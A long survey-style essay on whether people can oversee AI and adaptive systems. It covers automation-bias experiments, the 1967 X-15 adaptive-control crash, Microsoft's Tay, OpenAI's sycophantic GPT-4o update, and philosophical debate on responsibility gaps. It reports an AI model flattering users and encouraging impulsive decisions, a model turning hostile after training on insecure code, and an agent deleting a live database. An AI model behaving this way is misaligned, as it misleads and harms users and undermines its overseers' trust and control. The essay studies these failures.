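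Training does not reliably protect people from AI errors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for one of the two groups compared, and physicians who received those suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

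*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that researchers should count the correct AI answers people accept as well as the wrong ones they catch, because someone who rejects every answer catches all the mistakes but also rejects everything the AI got right. It cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its advice, whether or not it was right. The explanations improved accuracy no more than showing the AI's answer and its confidence.

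AI suggestions can improve people's accuracy overall even when many of the suggestions are wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) studied 122 questions on which an AI had been unsure of its answer. Seeing the AI's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI had got right. On the 76 it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. The average gain over all 122 questions was about 10 points, even though people adopted the AI's wrong answers more often than not.

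Some evidence from real clinics also suggests that doctors don't simply copy an AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, doctors with the chatbot's help wrote notes practically indistinguishable from those of doctors without it. However, this means the chatbot had no detectable effect on the doctors' decisions, so the trial provides little evidence on whether they could have told its good advice from its bad.

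### Knowing something the AI does not

The newest and largest review finds that a person and an AI together do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A person who is less accurate than an AI overall may still know things that it doesn't, in which case the two together ought to do better than either alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But only 171 of the results came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction for this review, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand, so some of the data may be wrong.

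The overall result is nevertheless close to that of a review the same three researchers had carried out in the ordinary way. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments with 370 results, mostly with older kinds of AI. The table shows how the human-AI pair performed relative to the better of the two alone, in standard deviations.

| Kind of experiment | Gain or loss |
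|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero, but it differs clearly from the loss on decisions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the review counted only studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 review, whose studies are almost all newer, suggests that the problem has not gone away.

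Two tasks in the 2024 review show why it matters whether people or the AI are more accurate on their own. In one experiment, people had help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When they tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone.

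If people's mistakes about the hotel reviews were independent of the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right in about 88% of cases (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.55). The participants would then have known a good deal that the AI didn't, but they couldn't tell when to use it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging whose answer to trust. This weakens the hope that human judgement will make up for the unpredictability of very capable systems, since those systems most often outperform their overseers.

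In a randomised trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used only conventional resources. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, more recent work suggests larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or use a workflow designed for collaboration. Training may therefore help doctors use good advice, even if it doesn't stop them from following bad advice.

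Pairs also seem to do better when they divide the work. In almost all the experiments in the 2024 review, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person's was final. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the task. The 2026 review includes more experiments that divided the work and finds that doing so is associated with better results, though other differences between the experiments might explain this.

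An average may also be the wrong measure of oversight. Suppose an AI makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and one of those mistakes would kill a patient. A doctor who prevents the death but adds ten trivial mistakes makes the average worse and is still well worth having. The experiments on flats and mammograms give little reason to expect people to be especially good at catching large mistakes, but they don't rule out that doctors who have examined the patient would be.

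### What automation leaves for people to do

Engineers met many of these problems long before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer did the routine work and an operator had to step in when something went wrong. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which often includes the hardest cases.

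Someone who used to run a plant by hand may be clumsy from lack of practice after a long spell of watching a computer do it, and will have to take over just when the plant is behaving oddly and needs more skill than usual. Manual operators used to come in up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a person who takes over in an emergency has no such time. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

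Monitoring automatic controls is also difficult. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings helps little, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The controls may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

Bainbridge saw a deeper problem when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do. The people asked to check the computer cannot use their own judgement to tell which of its decisions are wrong. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. The people who made the AI worse at spotting fake hotel reviews were in much the same position.

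The argument is weaker when an answer is easier to check than to find. A driver who could not have worked out the best route through a city can still see that the suggested route uses a closed road. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which surveys earlier work on over-reliance, notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

There is still little evidence that AI is eroding professional skill. In pilot interviews for *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, most participants did not fear losing their autonomy, though loss of skill came up as a risk. According to a review cited in the paper, any such loss will probably be gradual.

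Bainbridge wanted to keep the operators, and suggested letting them run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. She also wanted alarms for rare events, automatic systems whose failures are obvious, and automatic shutdown where stopping the process is cheap and simple. She thought that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise on a real fault.

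### Rules that count on a human check

Governments have made human oversight a condition for using AI in important decisions, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other official documents on the oversight of programs such as those that advise judges on whether to release a defendant before trial. It found that the policies rarely cited evidence that oversight works, and that most research suggested people could not do what the policies required.

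He argues that such rules can be worse than useless, because they reassure the public about a program that an agency perhaps should not be using at all. When the program does harm, the rules also let the agency and the company that sold it blame the junior official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

A later experiment for the European Commission supports the first part of his case. In it, 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests before fairness. So some may have followed the AI because they saw no reason to overrule it, and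 a better explanation would not have changed that.

Green wants an agency to justify each program in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to wait until the public has reviewed and approved the justification. The agency would then rely on a statistical prediction it could test, of how often the program and its overseers together will get a decision wrong, instead of hoping that each official judges well. Green does not conclude that programs should decide alone, or that governments should never use them.

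### Conditions under which oversight can work

The most hopeful reply to these findings is that researchers have mostly tested people under conditions in which they could not have learned to oversee anything. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical experiment gave people about 30 tasks in one session, without any practice, and never told them which answers were right. Only ten papers included any conditions with such feedback.

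Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. People and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone when people had explanations but no feedback, and 0.30 better when they had both. This is plausible, because people can learn to recognise a particular system's good explanations only if they find out which of its answers were right. But the estimate of 0.30 rests on 24 results, and the true effect could be zero. None of the experiments gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so other differences between the experiments may explain the apparent effect of feedback.

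Feedback is also hard to get in many jobs. A bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan, much as the two-option learner gets no more feedback on the option it has stopped trying. Feedback on an adaptive system goes out of date too, as the early safety tests of Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent did.

Even a well-informed overseer needs the power to act. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that oversight is effective only if the person can change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, has control over their own actions, and intends to reduce the risk. The lenders who cared more about their company than about fairness lacked the right intentions. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about a 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release, but the testers lacked the power to stop it. In *Don't blame me* (2026),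 overseers who had no meaningful choice before a drone crash felt that they had known less and had less to do with the outcome than overseers who had a choice.

Some simple measures help people use what they know. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on bad advice if they must decide before seeing it. A randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained serious errors. Those who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light rating each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others. But the traffic light came from three other AI models, so it would show green for any mistake that all of them shared. Information the overseer gathers independently, for instance by examining the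 patient, does not have this weakness.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also suggest dividing the work among several people. A radiologist might correct a report on one patient, while someone else monitors results across many patients and has the system retrained if those results get worse. Such checks can become less strict over time. In Utah, physicians review every prescription from a new AI at first, but only a sample later.

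A single overseer sees too few of a changing system's outputs to tell reliably when its error rate has risen. Suppose that a radiologist checks 20 of a program's reports a day, and that the program's error rate rises from 2% to 4%. Even a radiologist who catches every error would find only one extra error every two or three days, and could easily attribute it to chance. Someone who receives the corrections of 50 such radiologists would see the daily total rise from about 20 to about 40.

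## Adaptive systems in use: accidents, reversals and surveys

One of the best-documented failures of an adaptive system occurred on 15 November 1967, when an X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force used for research, broke up in flight and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call the accident the first and only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

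### Controls that tuned themselves

The X-15 rocket plane launched from a B-52 bomber at about 45,000 feet and could climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air. Moving the tail has a large effect in thick air but almost none at that height. A system that steadies the aircraft by moving the tail therefore needs a different gain at different heights. The gain is the number of degrees the tail moves for each degree per second of unwanted rotation. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gain. The third had a system called the MH-96, which set its own gain.

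NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 set its gain without measuring the air. The system raised the gain until its control loop began to oscillate slightly, at the verge of instability, and lowered it when the oscillation passed a preset size. This rule never changed, but the gain depended on what had just happened, so the same rotation could produce a different correction a minute later.

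The system flew 65 times from December 1961 and did well. It steadied the aircraft earlier during re-entry than fixed gains did, and its designers did not need accurate knowledge of the aerodynamics. It also compensated for faults, so pilots generally did not notice when an electronic component failed. Bainbridge later described this danger in automated plants.

Its makers knew of a serious weakness. At high gain, the system could command the tail surfaces to turn faster than their limit of 26 degrees per second. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a large command in one could leave no control over the other. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, lists a known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain among the factors that contributed to the crash.

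### The last flight

An electric motor in a wing-pod experiment began to arc a minute after launch. The experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble. According to NASA (2015), its designers did not know that the motor contained a high-voltage component. The arcing sent electrical noise through the aircraft. Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that noise of the right frequency affected the MH-96 in the same way as a real oscillation, so the system lowered the gain.

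Low gain would have mattered little in the atmosphere, but above it the X-15 steered with small rockets. The MH-96 switched these on when the average gain rose to 90% and off when it fell to 60%. The noise kept the gain down, so the rockets were off for most of the time that Adams needed them. No light or gauge showed this, and each time he had a manoeuvre to perform, the rockets had just come back on, so the aircraft responded.

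Adams eventually took manual control of the rockets. His main instrument was in a mode that pilots used only occasionally, and he seems to have read it as if it were in the usual one. He turned the aircraft further and further off its heading, until it was travelling sideways at 240,000 feet and went into a spin.

The MH-96 now failed in the opposite way. Adams's large control movements and the fast rotation masked the small oscillation that should have limited the gain, so the gain rose to its maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and fell into thicker air, where the gain should have dropped. Instead, the tail swung back and forth at its top speed, and this motion kept the gain high. The aircraft broke up less than five minutes after launch.

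### How much the investigators could explain

The X-15 radioed its gains, control movements and attitude to the ground, so investigators could reconstruct the failure almost second by second. Thompson and Welsh concluded that the system "functioned as designed" but that its design had not allowed for this combination of events. They did not absolve the adaptive system, but they did not blame it alone.

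Nobody could reasonably have predicted the whole sequence, but engineers could have predicted the fatal oscillation at the end. The later review explained it with describing functions, a mathematical technique from the early twentieth century for working out when a control system will oscillate. Jeb Orr, who worked on the review, thinks designers who rely only on simulation might have missed the oscillation.

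People on the ground could also have acted without any prediction. Their data became erratic a minute into the flight, and Adams reported warning lights, yet the flight controller kept telling him he was looking "real good". Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had called it off then.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight with a modern adaptive controller. The simulated aircraft recovered and completed the manoeuvre, and they concluded that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller. Their simulation does not support this conclusion. It represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, whereas Thompson and Welsh traced the trouble to noise in the gain changer. It also failed to reproduce Adams's recovery from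 the spin. At most, it shows that the newer controller can cope with one fault that Dydek and colleagues chose.

### What aviation did next

Thompson and Welsh concluded that a designer should be sure an adaptive system offers distinct advantages before accepting its complexity, because the X-15s with fixed gains had handled satisfactorily at more than six times the speed of sound.

Civil aviation has been more cautious still. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration had never certified an adaptive flight control system for civil airspace. Aircraft used gain scheduling instead. Engineers work out a set of gains for each combination of speed, height and configuration, and the computer looks up the right set in flight. They can test every set beforehand, but they cannot prepare one for every kind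 of damage an aircraft might suffer, and adaptive control would be most useful when an aircraft is damaged.

Jacklin reviewed 25 requirements of the software standard and judged that adaptive systems made six of them harder to meet. Most of the six concern stating in advance what the software must do and how to test that it does. In a report, Rockwell Collins and SIFT make the same point about certification in general, which assumes that someone can completely specify and verify correct behaviour before the system operates.

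As a compromise, NASA added a simple adaptive part to the conventional fixed-gain controller that flies its Space Launch System rocket. The adaptive part increases the controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its course and reduces it when unwanted vibrations appear. Engineers can analyse the conventional controller by established methods, and they kept the adaptive part simple so that they could predict its behaviour too. In 2013 NASA tested the system on a fighter aircraft that flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories.

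### A chatbot shaped by its users

The people who supply an adaptive system's experience may want it to misbehave. In March 2016 Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay, which talked like a young American woman. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would get smarter as people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its speech to individuals. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay was repeating offensive remarks within hours and eventually produced its own.

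In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), published two days after the launch, Microsoft apologised and said that Tay was offline. It also described its earlier chatbot XiaoIce, which some 40 million people in China were using happily. XiaoIce's success had given Microsoft some reason for confidence, but its users were a poor guide to how Twitter's would treat Tay. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort to abuse the chatbot. At the end of the post, which is reproduced in MSPoweruser's *Here's how Tay went wrong, and what Microsoft is doing about it*, the company conceded that it could not fully predict such misuse "without learning from mistakes".

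Tay is weaker evidence about learning than its fame suggests. A program that only repeats what users type can insult people without learning anything, and Microsoft did not publish a record showing which remarks Tay repeated and which it learned. The X-15's gain was recorded, so we know much more about how its control system behaved in the 1967 crash than about how Tay behaved in 2016.

### An update that users liked

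OpenAI's GPT-4o adapted more slowly. Its parameters were fixed between releases, but OpenAI used reactions from ChatGPT's users to train new versions. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made the model too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that before the release the update had done well in most of the company's standard tests, and a small group of users had tried it and liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and had not identified excessive agreement as the problem. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but none of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured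 it. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined badly. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the model's tendency to please users. This explanation is plausible and fits the laboratory results on retrained models, but outsiders cannot test it without access to the rewards and the intermediate versions of the model.

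The trial with users could hardly have revealed the fault, because the trial and the new reward both largely measured whether people approved of the model. The testers' unease was a better sign of trouble than the trial results. That does not show that such unease usually signals a real fault, since companies rarely report how often testers feel uneasy about an update that then causes no trouble.

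### A good average and a closed road

Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles driven by its driverless cars up to June 2026 and found that they had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on 11 November 2026 California barred the cars from its freeways. According to a report in Fortune that month, several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

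Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there was no collision. If so, the incident would not affect its statistic, because a count of injury crashes leaves out dangerous behaviour that injures nobody. Even a count that included such behaviour would be a poor measure of how the cars handle closures, because closures make up a tiny part of the 270 million miles.

A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi can reasonably rely on their average safety records, but the highway patrol needs to predict what the cars will do when an officer blocks the road. Cars that run the same software are also likely to make the same mistake in the same place, whereas human drivers differ. This makes a fleet's mistake more dangerous while it lasts, but easier to correct in every car once someone has found it.

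### Systems that change their own data

Driverless cars may also alter the traffic they have to predict. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, suggest that people may drive more cautiously or even irrationally near them, and so confuse the cars' software. Researchers call a forecast performative if it influences what it forecasts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction in a 2020 paper of that name, which studies what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on data that the model has affected.

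Suppose a navigation app forecasts that a road will take f minutes, and more drivers choose the road when f is low, so the journey takes 45 − 0.5f minutes. The app uses each journey time as its next forecast. If it first forecasts 20 minutes, the journey takes 35, then 27.5, then 31.25, and the forecasts settle at 30, where they are correct. Now suppose drivers react three times as strongly, so the journey takes 75 − 1.5f minutes. A forecast of 30 would still be correct, but if the app starts at 28, the journey takes 33 minutes, then 25.5, then 36.75, and the errors keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which retraining settles if the model affects the data weakly enough.

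Some adaptive flight controllers learn how an aircraft responds by comparing control movements with their results. Jacklin explains that once such a controller is flying well, it makes only tiny corrections, so the data contain little except sensor errors, and the controller may start learning from those. The two-option learner loses its evidence in much the same way. Engineers can add small deliberate disturbances, which improve the learning but make the flying worse, or switch the learning off while the aircraft is flying well.

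### Which days leave a record

Surprising behavior by an adaptive system is more likely to be reported than ordinary operation. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026), a review of medical AI, examines four troubled cases: IBM's Watson for Oncology, Epic's sepsis prediction program, eye screening in Thailand, and a program that disadvantaged Black patients by using the cost of care to estimate risk. Such cases can show how systems fail but not how often, because nobody collected the cases in which systems worked. Agyei also finds that hospitals and companies do not always make clear who should monitor these systems. When nobody is responsible for monitoring, failures may go unrecorded too.

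The X-15 is a rare exception because NASA also kept records of its uneventful flights. These records show that the gain deviated from its ideal value on every flight, usually without consequence. Someone who had only the record of the last flight might have concluded that such a deviation reliably signals disaster.

Even complete records may cover too few cases to establish an accident rate. The X-15 that carried the MH-96 adaptive system had one fatal crash in 65 flights, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.04% to 8%. The three X-15s made 199 flights in total, and this was the only fatal one. If the MH-96 had made no difference to safety, there would still have been about a one in three chance of the crash happening to the aircraft that carried it. The evidence against the MH-96 therefore comes almost entirely from the reconstruction of how it failed.

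### What the people who build them expect

Surveys record opinions, but they can include people who have seen adaptive systems in ordinary operation as well as in failure. For *Understanding Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems*, Calinescu, Mirandola and colleagues (2020) surveyed 51 researchers who work on software that monitors itself and its surroundings and reconfigures itself to keep meeting its goals. For example, an online service might switch between suppliers to keep its failure rate below a limit at the lowest cost.

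Thirty-six of the 51 thought such systems could deal with at least some changes that nobody had anticipated. They suggested that a system might detect such a change when its measurements stop matching its internal model, and then adapt its existing responses, create new ones or fall back on a safe default. The other 15 argued that a system can detect only the changes it was built to detect.

This disagreement is partly about words. A safe default for any unrecognised situation requires its designer to anticipate that something will go wrong, but not what. The X-15 case supports the minority view, however, because a safe default doesn't help if the system fails to detect that anything is unusual. The MH-96 monitored oscillation within one range of frequencies and could not distinguish electrical noise in that range from real oscillation.

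Nearly all the researchers (94%) said that the structure of a system's internal model could be uncertain, as well as the numbers in it. Yet in *Towards a Research Agenda for Understanding and Managing Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, a report on a 2023 seminar, Weyns, Calinescu and colleagues say that most research has dealt with unknown numbers, such as how often a component fails, and little has dealt with models that misrepresent the world. The right gain at 200,000 feet is an unknown number, whereas a model that leaves out an arcing motor's effect on the gain misrepresents the world. One speaker at the seminar proposed a core of functions that no adaptation may alter, which would at least let an observer predict what stays the same.

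These researchers are mostly academics with a professional interest in the success of self-adaptation. *Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems*, by Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, combines this survey with another of 54 researchers. It reports that the researchers did not agree on what uncertainty is, and that many of them saw guarantees for safety-critical systems as an unsolved problem.

Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies that build AI, and all six worried that their systems might behave unpredictably. One used the system only in confined spaces, another relied on backup systems, and two included an apology in their plans for an incident. A developer of medical software had removed some functions to make the system more predictable. The team then got fewer unexplained results, and so far it had managed to explain every faulty one.

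Six interviews cannot show how common this is, and nobody checked the developers' claims. But removing functions is a remedy that does not require forecasting everything a system might do. Patients lose whatever the missing functions would have done for them, and the developer did not estimate that loss.

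## Who is responsible when behaviour could not be foreseen

Two of the developers whom Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed had included an apology in their plans for an incident. They evidently expected to owe one even for behaviour they could not predict. Some philosophers would disagree, arguing that it is unfair to hold anyone responsible when an adaptive system does harm that nobody could have foreseen or controlled, a situation they call a responsibility gap.

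The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (2004) by Andreas Matthias, who starts from the way people already divide responsibility for ordinary things. If someone uses a candle normally and burns the house down, it is their own fault, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. With a more complicated machine, the manual tells the operator what to expect, and an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. Matthias thinks that learning machines upset this arrangement:

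1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. The maker of a conventional machine knows what it will do and tells the operator, so one of them can usually answer for the result.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules as it goes along, so neither of them can know what it will do in a particular case.
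4. Some of the harm it does is therefore outside anyone's knowledge and control.
5. It would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for that harm.

In one of Matthias's examples, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but could not have foreseen this wait, because the lift had adjusted its own settings to the traffic in the building. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors. Matthias doesn't think society can do without such machines, so he expects the responsibility gap to widen.

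He grants in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling this type of lift without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point", but several of his critics think it is the main point.

### Answering for a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, considers an autonomous drone that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its commander had ordered it to patrol the region and attack legitimate targets, but took no part in choosing this target. Under Himmelreich's demanding definition of control, the commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without that order. The commander does not control the bombing of these particular soldiers, because in slightly different circumstances the drone would have attacked someone else, or nobody. But the commander does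 control whether a drone that might bomb the wrong people takes off, and is responsible for taking that risk.

Himmelreich compares the commander with a killer who has two victims and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer could not have known which victim would die, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. He lacked an action prediction but had a perfect statistical prediction. In his fourth step, Matthias moves too quickly from the lack of an action prediction to a lack of knowledge and control.

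Matthias considers statistics, such as 97% of lifts running within 1% of their best performance, but says they are no guarantee against errors and so don't settle who is responsible. But people are often responsible for harm even when they couldn't be certain whether it would happen. A company planning to sell 10,000 such lifts should expect about 300 to perform worse. It can't predict which ones, but it can decide whether to sell them, what to tell buyers and how much money to set aside for compensation.

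Himmelreich's argument shows only that the commander has to justify the decision to send the drone, and the commander may have a good justification. The outcome the commander controls is that the drone flies and then either bombs something or doesn't, which is true of every flight. In another of Himmelreich's examples, a mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger both die. The commander must answer for the decision and perhaps apologise, but is not necessarily to blame. That depends partly on what evidence was available.

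Himmelreich also focuses on control and leaves open whether the commander knew enough to be responsible. That question matters when nobody had reason to expect the kind of harm that occurred. Before 2025, hardly anyone would have guessed that training a model on insecure code could make it hostile in unrelated conversations. A developer who released such a model then would have controlled the release but been in no position to know the risk, an excuse that is no longer available. Matthias's argument is therefore most convincing for the first accident of a new kind.

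### When everyone has taken care

Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that unpredictability does not excuse carelessness, let alone malice. He gives the example of an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle whose behaviour she can't predict, without trying to identify or reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. Any responsibility gaps must therefore occur when everyone involved has taken due care. But someone who takes due care with an ordinary machine is usually blameless too. Königs therefore asks what people could blamelessly do with an autonomous system that they would be blamed for doing with a conventional one, and he finds no clear answer in the literature.

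Responsibility for unforeseeable behaviour depends on what counts as due care. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse although nobody is culpable, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this comes close to begging the question, because it is still disputed whether reasonable standards can be set for AI as they are for bridges. This is a good reply, especially for systems that keep changing after their makers have tested them. Matthias imagines a robot dog that discovers it can save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a child. We cannot judge whether its maker took due care until we decide how thoroughly makers should test the gaits a robot might invent.

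Königs also argues that any remaining gaps would do little harm. If they occur only where people have been careful, they can't encourage carelessness. It may also be fair to make a company pay for damage even if it isn't to blame, as liability law sometimes does. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about what "gap" means. Königs accepts that one could define a gap as a problematic absence of responsibility, and says he would then deny that gaps exist.

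The dispute about war has higher stakes. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them without anyone being responsible for their deaths. Königs replies that a government can show respect for the dead in other ways, and that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which might even require autonomous weapons. That would be a strong reply if such weapons killed fewer civilians, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks the families of the dead are entitled to have somebody answer to them.

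In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher goes further than Königs and welcomes some responsibility gaps. A doctor who must choose which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed might be glad to leave the choice to a machine. But somebody still has to decide to let a machine make such choices, and that person can be asked to justify the decision.

### Taking responsibility in advance

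Some people answer for what others do because of their position. The US Army, as Himmelreich notes, makes commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. A hospital or a lift company could likewise appoint someone to answer for an adaptive system, whatever it learns. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people could take responsibility for harm done by AI simply by saying that they do. For some purposes they clearly could. A manager can promise to investigate, explain and compensate, and she breaks that promise if she doesn't. However, she can't make herself guilty by announcing it, so if the harm was nobody's fault, her promise doesn't change that.

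Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates responsibility gaps. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on governing groups of people and AI agents, describes his approach as corrective and forward-looking. This suits adaptive systems quite well, because their owners can usually change them. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its failed update to GPT-4o. But people who had made an impulsive decision because the model encouraged them might reasonably want more than an improved model for future users.

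Much of this disagreement arises because "responsible" can mean several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each with its own gap.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How AI can leave a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong | Nobody could individually have predicted or prevented a car crash |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | A doctor can't tell a patient why an AI system reached its diagnosis |
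| Public accountability | Officials explaining their actions to the public | A government relies on a private company's system that outsiders can't examine |
| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm and promote shared values | Engineers consider only the technical benefits of what they build |

Matthias's argument is about culpability, but the other responsibility gaps can appear even if a system never learns after its release. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite private contractors in the United States who would not or could not explain mistakes made by the systems that some states used to allocate welfare benefits. Those contractors might have been able to predict every decision and still have refused to explain any of them. Finding someone to blame for a crash would make engineers more attentive to preventing the next one only if they expected to be blamed themselves.

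### Blame falls on the nearest person

After an accident, people seldom conclude that nobody was responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems, and their media coverage, and found that blame tended to fall on a human operator who had little control over what happened. Elish compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

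The *Observer* column *Moral crumple zones* lists her cases, which include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver of an Uber test car. According to MIT Technology Review, media coverage of one accident encouraged the belief that a sophisticated autopilot was not at fault, despite much research showing that people are bad at taking over at the last minute. When the Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

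These few famous accidents show that this can happen, but not how often. An operator may also be partly at fault, and *The Accountability Horizon* cites an experiment in which laypeople spread responsibility across the people and the AI involved. But Elish's finding exposes a danger in simply appointing someone to answer for a system, because a company may appoint the person least able to refuse. Green feared the same for junior officials who have to oversee government programs.

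In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) object to the word "autonomous" because blaming the machine can protect its makers. When an AI agent deletes a company's live database, people may say only that it acted autonomously, even though someone gave it permission to delete databases and someone else chose to put it into use. Medsker and Virmani also think that no individual fully controls such a system, but several people can still each be responsible for part of what went wrong.

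### Reliable but unexplained

A company can compensate people for harm it can't explain. It is harder to say whether it should use a system it can't explain, and the answer seems to differ between a hospital and a bank.

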